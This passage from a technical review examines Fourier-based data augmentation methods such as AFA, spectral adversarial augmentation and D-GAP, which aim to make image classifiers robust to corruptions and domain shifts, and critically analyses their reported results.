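A method can avoid measuring the network by disturbing every frequency equally often. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, add to training images the same kind of single waves that Yin and colleagues added to test images for their heat maps. The method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), works as follows:

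1. For each of the three color channels, pick a frequency and a direction at random, with all frequencies equally likely.
2. Make a wave $U_c$ with that frequency and direction, scaled as for the heat maps.
3. Draw a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, which makes weak waves common and strong ones rare.
4. Replace the channel $x_c$ with $x_c+\sigma_c U_c$, cut off any values outside the allowed range, and keep the label.

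The word "auxiliary" refers to how the network trains on these striped images. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using their average and spread over recent images. Striped images have unusual averages that would distort this rescaling, so AFA gives them separate normalization layers. Training minimizes the average of the losses on ordinary and striped images.

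The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. APR-SP, Chen and colleagues' method, swaps amplitude spectra, and PRIME randomly changes an image's shapes, colors and frequencies.

| Network and training | Undamaged | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basic | 68.9 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 33.1 |
| ResNet-18, AFA | 68.2 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| ResNet-50, basic | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
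| ResNet-50, AFA | 76.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50, APR-SP | 71.9 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50, APR-SP and AFA | 74.4 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-50, PRIME | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-50, PRIME and AFA | 74.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 40.9 |

For the ResNet-50 with basic training, AFA added 7 to 8 points on damaged photographs but only 2 on the cartoons, paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. It slightly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-R. These results fit the earlier evidence that frequency reliance explains failures on noisy images better than failures on new styles.

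Vaish and colleagues conclude that AFA is better than APR-SP, with an ImageNet-C error score of 68.0 against 72.7 (lower is better). But Chen and colleagues reported 65.0 for APR-SP with the same architecture, so the gap may only mean that the rerun of APR-SP went badly. The finding that AFA helps when added to other methods is better supported, because it held for nearly every combination Vaish and colleagues tried.

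AFA raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 35.9%. Most of that gain depended on the separate normalization layers and second loss, without which accuracy reached only 33.3%.

In one comparison, searching for a network's weaknesses worked no better than adding random waves. AugMax is a version of AugMix that searches for the combination of image operations that most disrupts the network's predictions. When Vaish and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with AugMix and the same loss function, adding AugMax's search gave 36.5% on ImageNet-C and adding random waves (AFA) gave 36.8%. AugMax needs about eight times the computation of basic training, and AFA about twice.

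### Better heat maps and slightly better accuracy

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, had already added waves to AugMix's operations. They then measured the network's error rate on CIFAR-10 test images corrupted with each possible wave in turn. The last three columns show error rates in percent for waves of strength 2, half the strength Yin and colleagues used.

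| Training | Average over all waves | Worst wave | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 46 | 88 | 27.0 |
| AugMix | 28 | 83 | 10.9 |
| AugMix with waves | 9 | 15 | 9.9 |

Adding waves to AugMix cut the average error on waves by two thirds. The worst wave had fooled the network nearly every time, but now fooled it about one time in seven. The error on ordinary corruptions fell by only one point. Switching from basic training to AugMix had cut that error by 16 points but left the worst wave almost as harmful.

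A network can become robust to waves of every frequency and gain little robustness to anything else. Soklaski and colleagues end their paper by asking whether resistance to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably predicts resistance to corruptions made of those waves. Their figures suggest that it doesn't, as does Yin and colleagues' result with fog noise. Augmenting with waves also made the network somewhat worse on low-contrast images, another sign that changing contrast isn't equivalent to adding noise.

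### Changing the phases as well

Amplitude methods keep an image's phases fixed, although blur, noise and other damage can change them. *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation* (Lee, Lee and Myung, 2023) therefore alters the phases too, by an amount that depends on each wave's strength. It divides the amplitude spectrum into two-by-two blocks of frequencies and calls the phase of the strongest wave in each block vital. A strong wave contributes more to the image, so an error in its phase moves more of the image's content.

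One version adds small random angles to the phases, typically about 0.06° for vital phases and 0.8° for the others on CIFAR-10. Another version keeps the vital phases and replaces the rest, up to three quarters of the total, with phases from fractal images. The full method combines both with the amplitude swaps of APR-SP.

The gains over APR-SP are small. The error rate fell from 8.7% to 8.4% on CIFAR-10-C, from 31.5% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 41.0% to 39.4% on the corrupted version of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where PRIME's error rate was lower, at 38.3%. Still, replacing so many phases did no apparent harm, which suggests that the phases of weaker waves contain little information needed for classification. The rule for choosing phases depends only on the image, so this method isn't aimed at a particular network's weaknesses either.

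### Measuring reliance, then attacking it

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *When Neural Networks Fail to Generalize?*, measured which frequencies a trained network was weak at, then aimed the augmentation at them. They began with Yin and colleagues' heat map, in which every added wave has the same strength, but gave each wave the average amplitude of the training images at its frequency. This made low-frequency waves much stronger than high-frequency ones, as they are in photographs.

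They trained networks on handwritten digits with different methods and compared both kinds of map for each network. Total error in the original map was unrelated to accuracy on other sets of digits, but networks with lower total error in the new map were clearly more accurate. This is evidence that a measure of sensitivity should account for how strong each frequency is, although it comes from small networks and one simple task. The new maps also show that networks are most sensitive at low frequencies, but this is partly because the method adds the strongest waves there.

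Spectral adversarial data augmentation then uses the map to make difficult training images. Starting from an image's amplitudes, randomly changed by up to 20%, it takes as many as five steps of the form

$$A_{t+1}=A_t\left\{1+0.08\;\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_t}\right)M\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $M$ is the network's error rate in the map at that frequency. The sign of the gradient determines whether to strengthen or weaken the wave, whichever increases the loss. If $M=0.9$, each step changes the amplitude by 7.2%, and five steps in the same direction can raise it by 42%. If $M=0.1$, five steps raise it by only 4%. The phases stay fixed, and the process stops early if the network's answer changes.

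Zhang and colleagues trained on the MNIST digits and tested on four other digit sets. Average accuracy was 49.3% with plain training, 72.5% with AugMix and 76.6% with three adversarial images per original. The four-point lead over AugMix is a fairer estimate of what the adversarial images add than the paper's component tests, which suggest a larger effect. In one test, removing two adversarial images lowered accuracy by at least 20 points on every test set, but it also left the network with one altered copy of each image instead of three, and AugMix alone did much better than this reduced version.

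They also replaced the adversarial changes with random changes of up to 20%, and accuracy fell. But the adversarial images start with random changes of the same size and then receive up to five further steps. So the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of aiming the changes from the benefit of making them larger.

*DFM-X*, by Shunxin Wang, Brune and colleagues, measures reliance more directly, using the dominant frequency maps from their research on shortcuts. During training, the method takes an image of one class, such as a truck, and keeps only the frequencies that an earlier network had used to recognize another class, such as a ship. The image is still labeled "truck", so those frequencies are no longer associated only with ships.

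With half of the training images filtered this way, a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, while its accuracy on uncorrupted images stayed at 92.1%. AugMix, which adds general variety without measuring the model's shortcuts, did better on the corrupted images, at 83.5%, and combining the two methods gave 84.6%.

### Adversarial amplitude statistics and dropout

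He et al. use two adversarial modules, one for low frequencies and one for the whole spectrum. They base the design on Pinson et al.'s equation for how the training images determine which frequencies a network uses. They argue that the network can't learn to rely on a shortcut if the dominant frequencies keep changing.

The first module changes the overall level and spread of the low-frequency amplitudes:

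1. Select a rectangle at the center of the spectrum, with sides of random length up to half those of the full spectrum.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the amplitudes inside it, separately for each color channel.
3. Measure how much these two numbers vary among the images in the current batch, which gives $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$.
4. Replace each amplitude $A$ in the rectangle with
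$$A'=\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma}\,(\sigma+d_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma)+\mu+d_\mu\Sigma_\mu .$$
5. Adjust $d_\mu$ and $d_\sigma$ five times, each time by 1 in the direction that increases the loss, and rebuild the image with its original phases.

If $\mu=100$, $\sigma=20$, $\Sigma_\mu=15$ and $\Sigma_\sigma=4$, one step upward in both raises the mean to 115 and the spread to 24, so an amplitude of 140 becomes 163 and one of 80 becomes 91. The module can adjust only two numbers per color channel, so it can't single out a particular frequency. It searches for the most damaging overall change to the broad areas of the image, such as a change in brightness or contrast.

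The second module, amplitude dropout, does act on individual frequencies. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each amplitude and rescales these gradients to between 0 and 1. It then removes each frequency with a probability equal to its rescaled value. (The formula in the paper subtracts the maximum where it should subtract the minimum, so as printed it would never remove anything.) Removing a frequency means setting its amplitude to zero, so its phase no longer has any effect. Dropout can therefore erase parts of edges and shapes, unlike amplitude mixing.

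He and colleagues tested this on single-source generalization, which is harder than the leave-one-domain-out tests described earlier. The network trains on one PACS style and is tested on the other three, so the baseline averages 46% instead of about 80%. The table shows accuracy in percent and also includes the digit test and the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

| Training | Digits | PACS | CIFAR-10-C |
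|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.29 | 46.09 | 54.08 |
| FACT | – | 59.10 | – |
| AugMix | 72.45 | 62.47 | 75.28 |
| Spectral adversarial augmentation | 76.56 | 65.71 | 77.33 |
| FFM | 73.45 | 70.4 | 77.77 |
| Adversarial statistics and dropout | 81.39 | 67.91 | 78.33 |

The two modules together beat FACT by 8.8 points on PACS, but FFM, another frequency method, scored 70.4 in the same table, 2.5 points more than the two modules, so the claim to outperform the state of the art fails on PACS. Many of the other scores are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published two years earlier, so the table doesn't compare methods that one group tuned and ran under the same conditions.

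The method also helped with a real change of cameras. In person re-identification, a program searches a collection of surveillance camera pictures for other pictures of the same person. When the group trained on one collection and tested on another, the method raised mean average precision, a score for how highly the correct pictures rank, from 27.9 to 33.8. With the collections swapped, it raised the score from 25.0 to 34.2. Spectral adversarial augmentation reached 33.1 and 30.0 on the same two tests.

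Their PACS experiments suggest that dropout, the part of the method that selects individual frequencies by their gradients, contributed little beyond the low-frequency module. Without the extra loss term that rewards consistent predictions, the low-frequency module alone scored 65.5% and dropout alone scored 63.3%. With that term, adding dropout to the low-frequency module raised accuracy from 66.5% to 67.9%, which is 1.4 points of a total gain of almost 22. The group didn't compare either module with random changes of the same strength, so the experiments don't show how much the gradients mattered.

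### Do older augmentations create frequency shortcuts?

He and colleagues also claim that earlier augmentations make networks use more frequency shortcuts, and that their better scores give a false impression of generalization. They tested this on ImageNet-10 using the dominant frequency maps from Shunxin Wang and colleagues. The table gives the true and false positive rates on the filtered images, averaged over the ten classes.

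| ResNet-18 training | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Style augmentation | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| FACT | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Low-frequency module alone | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| Dropout alone | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| Both modules | 21.2% | 3.0% |

According to He and colleagues, a shortcut should raise both the true-positive and false-positive rates. But for AugMix, style augmentation and FACT, the true-positive rate fell while the false-positive rate rose, though the rise was less than one percentage point for AugMix and FACT. These networks had become worse at recognizing a class from its dominant frequencies, whereas a stronger shortcut would have made them better at it.

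The larger rise for style augmentation, from 4.1% to 9.0%, could also mean that the network's answers on badly degraded images had become more evenly spread across the classes. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would have a false positive rate of 10%, and all the rates in the table are below that.

Only the two modules together lowered both rates, which is some evidence that the combination reduces shortcuts. However, the test uses the older one-at-a-time search for dominant frequencies, which can miss sets that the later random search finds. He and colleagues acknowledge that the metric's reliability is still an open question. The table is therefore weak evidence for their method, and it doesn't support the criticism of the older methods.

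### Gradient-guided mixing in D-GAP

D-GAP, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, uses gradients to decide how much to mix at each frequency. FACT picks one random mixing weight for the whole spectrum, whereas D-GAP calculates a separate weight for every frequency in every training image. Given a labeled image $x_1$ and a second image $x_2$ from another domain, it works as follows:

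1. Compute the amplitudes $A_1$ and $A_2$ of the two images, and keep the phase of $x_1$.
2. Classify $x_1$ and compute the loss. The sensitivity map is the absolute size of the loss gradient with respect to each amplitude,
$$G(u,v)=\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial A_1(u,v)}\right| .$$
3. Standardize the map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives $\tilde G$.
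4. Turn each value into a mixing weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $D=1/(1+e^{-\tilde G})$, and cut off weights outside a preset range.
5. Mix the amplitudes, $A_{\text{mix}}=(1-D)A_1+D A_2$, and rebuild an image $\hat x_f$ with the phase of $x_1$.
6. Mix the original images pixel by pixel, $\hat x_p=(1-\lambda_1)x_1+\lambda_1x_2$.
7. Blend the two results, $\hat x=(1-\lambda_2)\hat x_f+\lambda_2\hat x_p$, and train on $\hat x$ with the label of $x_1$.

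For example, if a frequency has amplitude 100 in the first image and 40 in the second, the mixed amplitude depends on the sensitivity at that frequency:

| Sensitivity | Mixing weight $D$ | Mixed amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 0.88 | 47 |
| One above | 0.73 | 56 |
| At the mean | 0.50 | 70 |
| One below | 0.27 | 84 |

The resulting amplitude is close to the second image's at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, and keeps most of the original where the network is least sensitive.

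The sigmoid makes the differences in mixing much smaller than the differences in sensitivity. If a tenth of the frequencies have a sensitivity of 10 and the rest have a sensitivity of 1, the sensitive ones are three standard deviations above the mean and the others are a third of a standard deviation below it. The sigmoid converts these to weights of 0.95 and 0.42, so a tenfold difference in sensitivity becomes roughly a twofold difference in mixing. D-GAP therefore mixes quite strongly at all frequencies, and more strongly still at the most sensitive ones.

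Standardization also removes the overall size of the gradients. If a network became equally robust at every frequency, its gradients would be small, but slight differences among them would still put some frequencies well above the mean. So the map ranks the frequencies within one image but doesn't measure how much the network depends on any of them.

D-GAP changes amplitudes only within a square window half as wide and half as tall as the spectrum, which covers a quarter of all frequencies. Wang and colleagues recommend this size for every dataset. The window is presumably centered on the low frequencies, as in Fourier Domain Adaptation. If so, amplitude mixing doesn't change the finest detail, even when the network is highly sensitive to it.

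For the pixel blend, they recommend setting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6. With both at 0.4, the final image is 60% the amplitude-mixed version, 24% the original and 16% the second image. In the earlier example with the rows [0, 4, 0, 0] and [4, 2, 0, 2], mixing the amplitudes evenly gave [1, 4, 1, 0] and mixing the pixels evenly gave [2, 3, 0, 1]. Averaging these two results gives [1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5]. The original spike is still the brightest pixel, but the second row's spike appears faintly beside it.

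For iWildCam, Camelyon17 and BirdCalls, the second image comes from another training domain, so D-GAP uses no images from the test domain. Galaxy10 has only one training telescope, so D-GAP uses unlabeled images from the other telescope's test set instead.

Computing the gradients takes an extra pass through the network. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, a training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 63 for FACT and 24 for plain training. Memory use was the same as for plain training and less than half that of FACT. They suggest saving time by updating the maps only occasionally, using lower-resolution maps, or training a small program to predict them. Occasional updates seem the most promising, since the network's sensitivities probably change slowly during training.

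Aiming the augmentation seems to help somewhat, since D-GAP scored 0.3 to 2.9 points higher on the four real-world datasets than the best version with a fixed mixing pattern.

### What a sensitivity map shows

The gradient with respect to an amplitude gives the effect of a very small change in that amplitude, with everything else held constant, so it can be a poor guide to the large changes that mixing makes. The earlier brightness counter is an extreme case. It uses only brightness, but because it checks whether the rounded total is even or odd, a tiny change in brightness almost never affects its answer, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A neural network isn't that abrupt, but its loss can also be flat near a training image and steep a little farther away.

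For small changes, the effect of D-GAP's mixing on the loss is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{loss}\approx\sum_{u,v} g(u,v)\,D(u,v)\,\bigl[A_2(u,v)-A_1(u,v)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the gradient with its sign. D-GAP discards the sign, so mixing at a sensitive frequency may make the image easier to classify. The adversarial methods use the sign to make sure that a change is harmful, at least to begin with. D-GAP is therefore better described as randomizing the sensitive frequencies than as attacking them.

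The formula also shows why the scale of the amplitudes matters. If frequency A has an amplitude of 1,000 and a gradient of 0.001, while B has an amplitude of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, the network is ten times as sensitive to B by gradient alone. But a 10% change in amplitude changes the loss by 0.1 at A and only 0.01 at B. Amplitudes in photographs differ at least this much between low and high frequencies, so the two measures can rank frequencies in opposite orders. D-GAP uses the gradient alone. Zhang and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that this may be the wrong choice, since sensitivity predicted accuracy on new domains only after they accounted for amplitude. However, their maps contain error rates instead of gradients, and nobody seems to have tried D-GAP with gradients multiplied by amplitude.

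Even a perfect measure of reliance wouldn't show whether the reliance is harmful. A network that recognizes zebras by their stripes should be sensitive to the stripes' frequencies, and the stripes are good evidence at any camera. Yet D-GAP would change those frequencies most. In tissue, stain amount and cell density both affect the low frequencies, so a network that depends on stain color and one that depends on cell density could have similar sensitivity maps. He et al., who present such maps for their own networks, note that the maps show only relative sensitivity, not whether a network uses shortcuts.

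Wang and colleagues accept this in the latest version of their paper, which describes the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity that doesn't directly identify spurious features. To test whether the maps are at least related to the domain, they took the most sensitive frequencies in each image of a pair and computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of frequencies in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Some pairs shared a class but not a domain, and others shared a domain but not a class.

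| Dataset and frequencies compared | Same class, different domain | Same domain, different class | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy10, top 10% | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.05 |
| Galaxy10, top 30% | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.18 |
| Office-Home, top 10% | 0.277 | 0.304 | 0.05 |
| Office-Home, top 30% | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.18 |

The last column is the overlap of two random sets of the same size. In every row, pairs from the same domain overlap more than pairs from the same class, so the maps contain some information about the domain, but the differences are tiny. In the first row, two galaxy images share about 71% of their most sensitive frequencies whether they have the same class or the same telescope. Most of what the maps have in common must therefore come from something else, such as the network itself or properties that all the images share. Wang and colleagues don't report the overlap for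 pairs that differ in both class and domain, which would have shown how much comes from these other sources.

A newer approach, used in *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026), compares gradients across training domains. The paper applies it to dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few artificial images. The method computes a gradient for each domain, transforms it into spatial frequencies, and scores how well the gradients' directions agree at each frequency. It treats scores near 1, where the domains agree, as a sign of information about the class, and scores near 0, where they conflict, as a sign of noise specific to one domain.

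This addresses the right question more directly than D-GAP does, because it tests whether a frequency is useful in the same way in several domains. But it needs labeled images from more than one domain, so it couldn't be used on Galaxy10, which has only one training telescope. It is also subject to Gao and colleagues' finite-domain effect. If tumor patches happen to be darker at all three training hospitals, the gradients for darkness will be consistent across hospitals even if the link is accidental. Robust domain features may also be mistaken for noise, since savanna helps to identify elephants only at cameras in places where elephants live.

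## Which shifts respond to amplitude mixing, and what does pixel mixing add?

Amplitude mixing should work best when the new domain uses a different instrument, because instruments mostly change the strength of an image's waves rather than their position. Scores on real datasets roughly agree. In tests of D-GAP's components, mixing amplitudes alone added 24 points on a new telescope but only 4 on new camera traps. Pixel mixing alone lowered accuracy on two of four datasets, by more than 20 points on one of them, but adding a small amount of it to amplitude mixing helped on all four.

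### Blur as a change of amplitude

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Suppose the weights are ½ for the pixel itself and ¼ for each neighbor. If the image is a single wave in a row of four pixels, with brightness $\cos(\pi kn/2)$ at pixel $n$, the average is

$$\tfrac14\cos\tfrac{\pi k(n-1)}{2}+\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi kn}{2}+\tfrac14\cos\tfrac{\pi k(n+1)}{2}=\left[\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi k}{2}\right]\cos\tfrac{\pi kn}{2}.$$

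This is the same wave in the same place, multiplied by the factor in brackets, which is 1, ½, 0 and ½ for $k$ from 0 to 3. Since every image is a sum of waves, the blur multiplies each term of its Fourier transform by such a factor:

$$F_{\text{blurred}}(u,v)=H(u,v)\,F(u,v).$$

Optical engineers call $H$ the instrument's transfer function. For a symmetric blur, $H$ is real at every frequency, and wherever it is positive, the blur changes the amplitude but not the phase.

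The table shows the effect on the spike [0, 4, 0, 0] and on a second object, a spike at the first pixel.

| Row of pixels | Amplitudes at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Phases at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First object, sharp: [0, 4, 0, 0] | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |
| First object, blurred: [1, 2, 1, 0] | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0°, −90°, none, 90° |
| Second object, blurred: [2, 1, 0, 1] | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0°, 0°, none, 0° |

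Suppose the training images come from a sharp instrument and the new instrument blurs. Replacing the amplitudes of the sharp picture of the first object with those of the blurred picture of the second gives [1, 2, 1, 0], which is what the new instrument would have recorded for the first object. Mixing the same two pictures equally, pixel by pixel, gives [1, 2.5, 0, 0.5], which shows both objects.

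The swap is exact here because the two objects have the same amplitudes when sharp. Normally the partner's amplitudes reflect its own content as well as the instrument's blur, so the swap transfers some of both. Galaxy images are probably a favorable case because most show one bright object on a dark sky.

Amplitude mixing can also imitate a blurrier instrument much better than a sharper one. Blurring has removed the wave at $k=2$ from [1, 2, 1, 0], along with its phase. If we give this row the sharp amplitudes 4, 4, 4, 4 and set the missing phase to 0°, we get [2, 2, 2, −2], which is nothing like the original spike. The Galaxy10 experiments go in the easier direction, with the sharper DECaLS survey for training and the older SDSS survey for testing.

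### Sensor changes that affect phase

A strongly defocused lens spreads each point of light into a nearly flat disk. The one-dimensional equivalent is a blur with three weights of ⅓, whose factors are 1, ⅓, −⅓ and ⅓. The negative factor at $k=2$ changes that wave's phase by 180°, which swaps its light and dark bands. This blur turns [0, 3, 0, 0] into [1, 1, 1, 0]. Combining the new amplitudes with the old phases instead gives [0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5], so an amplitude swap can't reproduce the defocused picture.

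Lopsided blurs shift phases by other angles. For example, smearing half of the spike onto its right-hand neighbor gives [0, 2, 2, 0] and changes the phase at $k=1$ from −90° to −135°. Sensor noise scrambles the phases of weak waves, and a new viewing angle or magnification moves the edges.

Not all color shifts are purely changes in amplitude. Making one color channel uniformly stronger multiplies all of its amplitudes by the same number, but a telescope filter that admits different wavelengths brightens some parts of a galaxy more than others. A heavier tissue stain also acts unevenly, darkening nuclei more than pale areas, but this is close to an ordinary change of contrast and brightness, so it mostly affects amplitude.

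*PhaseAT* (2026) similarly observes that, in medical images, changes of scanner and protocol often appear in the amplitude spectrum, while phase largely preserves geometry. But unlike amplitude mixing, its method keeps the amplitudes fixed and alters the phases adversarially during training, so knowing which spectrum a shift affects evidently doesn't determine which one to alter.

### Why a new background changes both spectra

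The Fourier transform of a camera-trap photograph is the sum of two transforms, one for the animal and one for everything around it. Each transform contributes a complex number at each frequency, so the amplitude and phase of the sum depend on both the animal and its surroundings. In the next table, the animal is a pixel with brightness 4 and a tree is a pixel with brightness 2.

| Scene | Amplitudes at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Phases at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
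|---|---|---|
| Animal alone: [0, 4, 0, 0] | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |
| Tree on its left: [2, 4, 0, 0] | 6, 4.5, 2, 4.5 | 0°, −63°, 180°, 63° |
| Tree on its right: [0, 4, 2, 0] | 6, 4.5, 2, 4.5 | 0°, −117°, 180°, 117° |
| Tree farther away: [0, 4, 0, 2] | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |

The scene with a tree on the left and the scene with the tree on the right have identical amplitudes. Swapping amplitudes between them changes nothing, so it can't discourage a network from using the tree's side as evidence of the species.

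Amplitude mixing can still disturb a background in other cases. If we give [2, 4, 0, 0] the amplitudes of the scene with the distant tree, the result is about [0.4, 3.9, −0.4, 2.1]. The tree beside the animal almost disappears, and another appears where the partner image had one. This happens because amplitudes depend on the distances between objects, but not on which side each object is on. In a photograph with thousands of details, the effect is more likely to be a diffuse texture that covers the animal too.

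*Domain Generalization with Fourier Transform and Soft Thresholding* (2023) reports that when whole images were mixed, the background's influence was too large to neglect, especially in a full swap, so it applies the mixing only to the region of interest. Saito and Hotta filter phase as well as amplitude, removing low frequencies that they associate with the domain.

### Amplitude mixing on four datasets

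Wang and colleagues tested D-GAP with its components removed or replaced. The table gives scores on new domains, measured by macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and by accuracy for the other two datasets. The masked versions replace the sensitivity map with a fixed pattern that selects low frequencies, high frequencies or a ring of frequencies.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
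|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Amplitude mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Low-frequency mask | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| High-frequency mask | 35.4 | 95.4 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| Ring mask | 34.3 | 94.0 | 36.5 | 77.1 |
| Full D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

The size of a gain on new domains says little by itself, because the datasets leave different amounts of room for improvement. It is more informative to compare it with the gain on familiar domains, where the instrument and background haven't changed. For amplitude mixing alone, the gains in points were:

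| Dataset | Gain on familiar domains | Gain on new domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| BirdCalls | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Galaxy10 | 1.5 | 23.6 |

On Galaxy10 and BirdCalls, almost all of the benefit was specific to the new telescope or microphones, as we would expect if amplitude mixing imitates a change of instrument. On iWildCam, the classifier improved slightly more on the cameras it was trained on than on new ones. Camelyon17 is also a sensor shift, but its pretrained baseline lost less than a point at the new hospital, so amplitude mixing had little loss to recover.

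Galaxy10 is also the only one of the four datasets on which D-GAP takes amplitudes from test images. This access to the test domain probably accounts for part of the difference between its 23.6-point gain and the much smaller gains on the other datasets.

### Random mixing and gradient-guided mixing

*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) presented a simpler method, Frequency-Pixel Connect, six months before the same group published D-GAP. Like D-GAP, it mixes both amplitudes and pixels, but it uses a single random mixing weight inside a square of the spectrum and no gradients. It scored 36.3 on iWildCam, 96.3 on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls. D-GAP scored 0.5, 0.1 and 2.4 points higher, respectively.

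The fixed masks gave a similar result. The low-frequency mask was the best of the three on every dataset, and D-GAP beat it by 0.8 points on iWildCam, 0.3 on Camelyon17, 2.3 on BirdCalls and 2.9 on Galaxy10. Even the worst mask on each dataset kept more than half of D-GAP's total gain, so changing the amplitudes at all seems to matter much more than which ones are changed.

The first two of these leads are too small to mean much. The no-augmentation scores in the D-GAP table come from *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024), which reports 95% confidence intervals of ±0.6 on iWildCam over 15 runs and ±0.9 on Camelyon17 over 20 runs. Wang and colleagues averaged Frequency-Pixel Connect over only five runs. With the same spread between runs, the interval for five iWildCam runs would be at least ±1. Networks trained with augmentation on Camelyon17 varied less in Qu and Xie's experiments, with an interval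 of ±0.4 over 20 runs, but that still corresponds to about ±0.8 over five.

Guidance may help on BirdCalls and Galaxy10, but D-GAP also differs from the older random version in how strongly it mixes. D-GAP's weights are centered on 0.5, while the random version draws a weight between zero and a maximum. A fair test of guidance would match the average mixing strength and change only how that strength varies across frequencies.

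The two papers can't be compared on Galaxy10, because their results differ even where the method is the same:

| Galaxy10, new telescope | Frequency-Pixel Connect paper | D-GAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| Amplitude mixing only | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| Both | 62.3 | 83.4 |

The pixel-mixing formula didn't change between the papers, yet its score rose by almost 18 points. The score without augmentation on the familiar telescope also rose, from 80.4 to 93.6. Something else about the training or data must have changed, so we can safely credit very little of the 21-point difference in the last row to the gradients. Amplitude mixing beat pixel mixing in both papers, by 8.0 and 9.7 points.

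### What pixel mixing adds

Pixel mixing alone reduced the score at Camelyon17's new hospital from 91.4% to 69.8%. Mislabeling is a likely reason, because D-GAP, unlike MixUp, keeps only the first image's label. Tumor and normal patches are equally common in Camelyon17, so if partners are chosen regardless of class, about half of the mixed patches labeled "normal" also contain tumor cells. On iWildCam, mixing can likewise add a faint animal to an empty frame that is still labeled "empty".

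Wrong labels may not fully explain the result, though. Gao and colleagues' ordinary MixUp scored 69.4% on Camelyon17 and 28.9 on iWildCam, close to the pixel-only scores of 69.8% and 29.1 in the D-GAP experiment. Gao and colleagues trained their Camelyon17 network from random weights, so the similar Camelyon17 scores suggest that pixel mixing removed the benefit of pretraining in D-GAP's pixel-only network, or that the network never benefited from pretraining.

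In the full method, the second image contributes far less. With pixel-mixing weight $\lambda_1$ and blending weight $\lambda_2$, the final image is

$$\hat x=(1-\lambda_2)\,\hat x_f+\lambda_2(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1+\lambda_1\lambda_2\,x_2,$$

where $\hat x_f$ is the amplitude-mixed version of $x_1$. The partner $x_2$ therefore contributes only $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ of the pixels. In the earlier example with both weights at 0.4, this was 16%, compared with 40% for pixel mixing alone. The label is then much more likely to match what the picture mostly shows.

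Adding this diluted form of pixel mixing to amplitude mixing raised scores in all eight comparisons, though some of the gains are within the likely noise. D-GAP gained 1.2 points on iWildCam, 0.7 on Camelyon17, 3.1 on BirdCalls and 5.5 on Galaxy10. Frequency-Pixel Connect gained 2.1, 1.0, 3.2 and 3.8 on the same datasets.

Wang and colleagues also varied the two weights on Galaxy10 and BirdCalls. Scores on familiar domains stayed fairly stable, while scores on new ones fell when both weights were large. A large $\lambda_2$ did less harm when $\lambda_1$ was small, and moderate values of both tended to work best. This fits the formula, since the partner's share is large only when both weights are large.

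The group's explanation for the benefit is that amplitude mixing causes blurring and artifacts, and that pixel mixing restores detail. The restored detail can only come from the $x_1$ term, because the partner's details belong to another picture. But adding some of the original image back is the same as mixing the amplitudes less strongly. The first two terms of the formula have the phase of $x_1$, so together they equal

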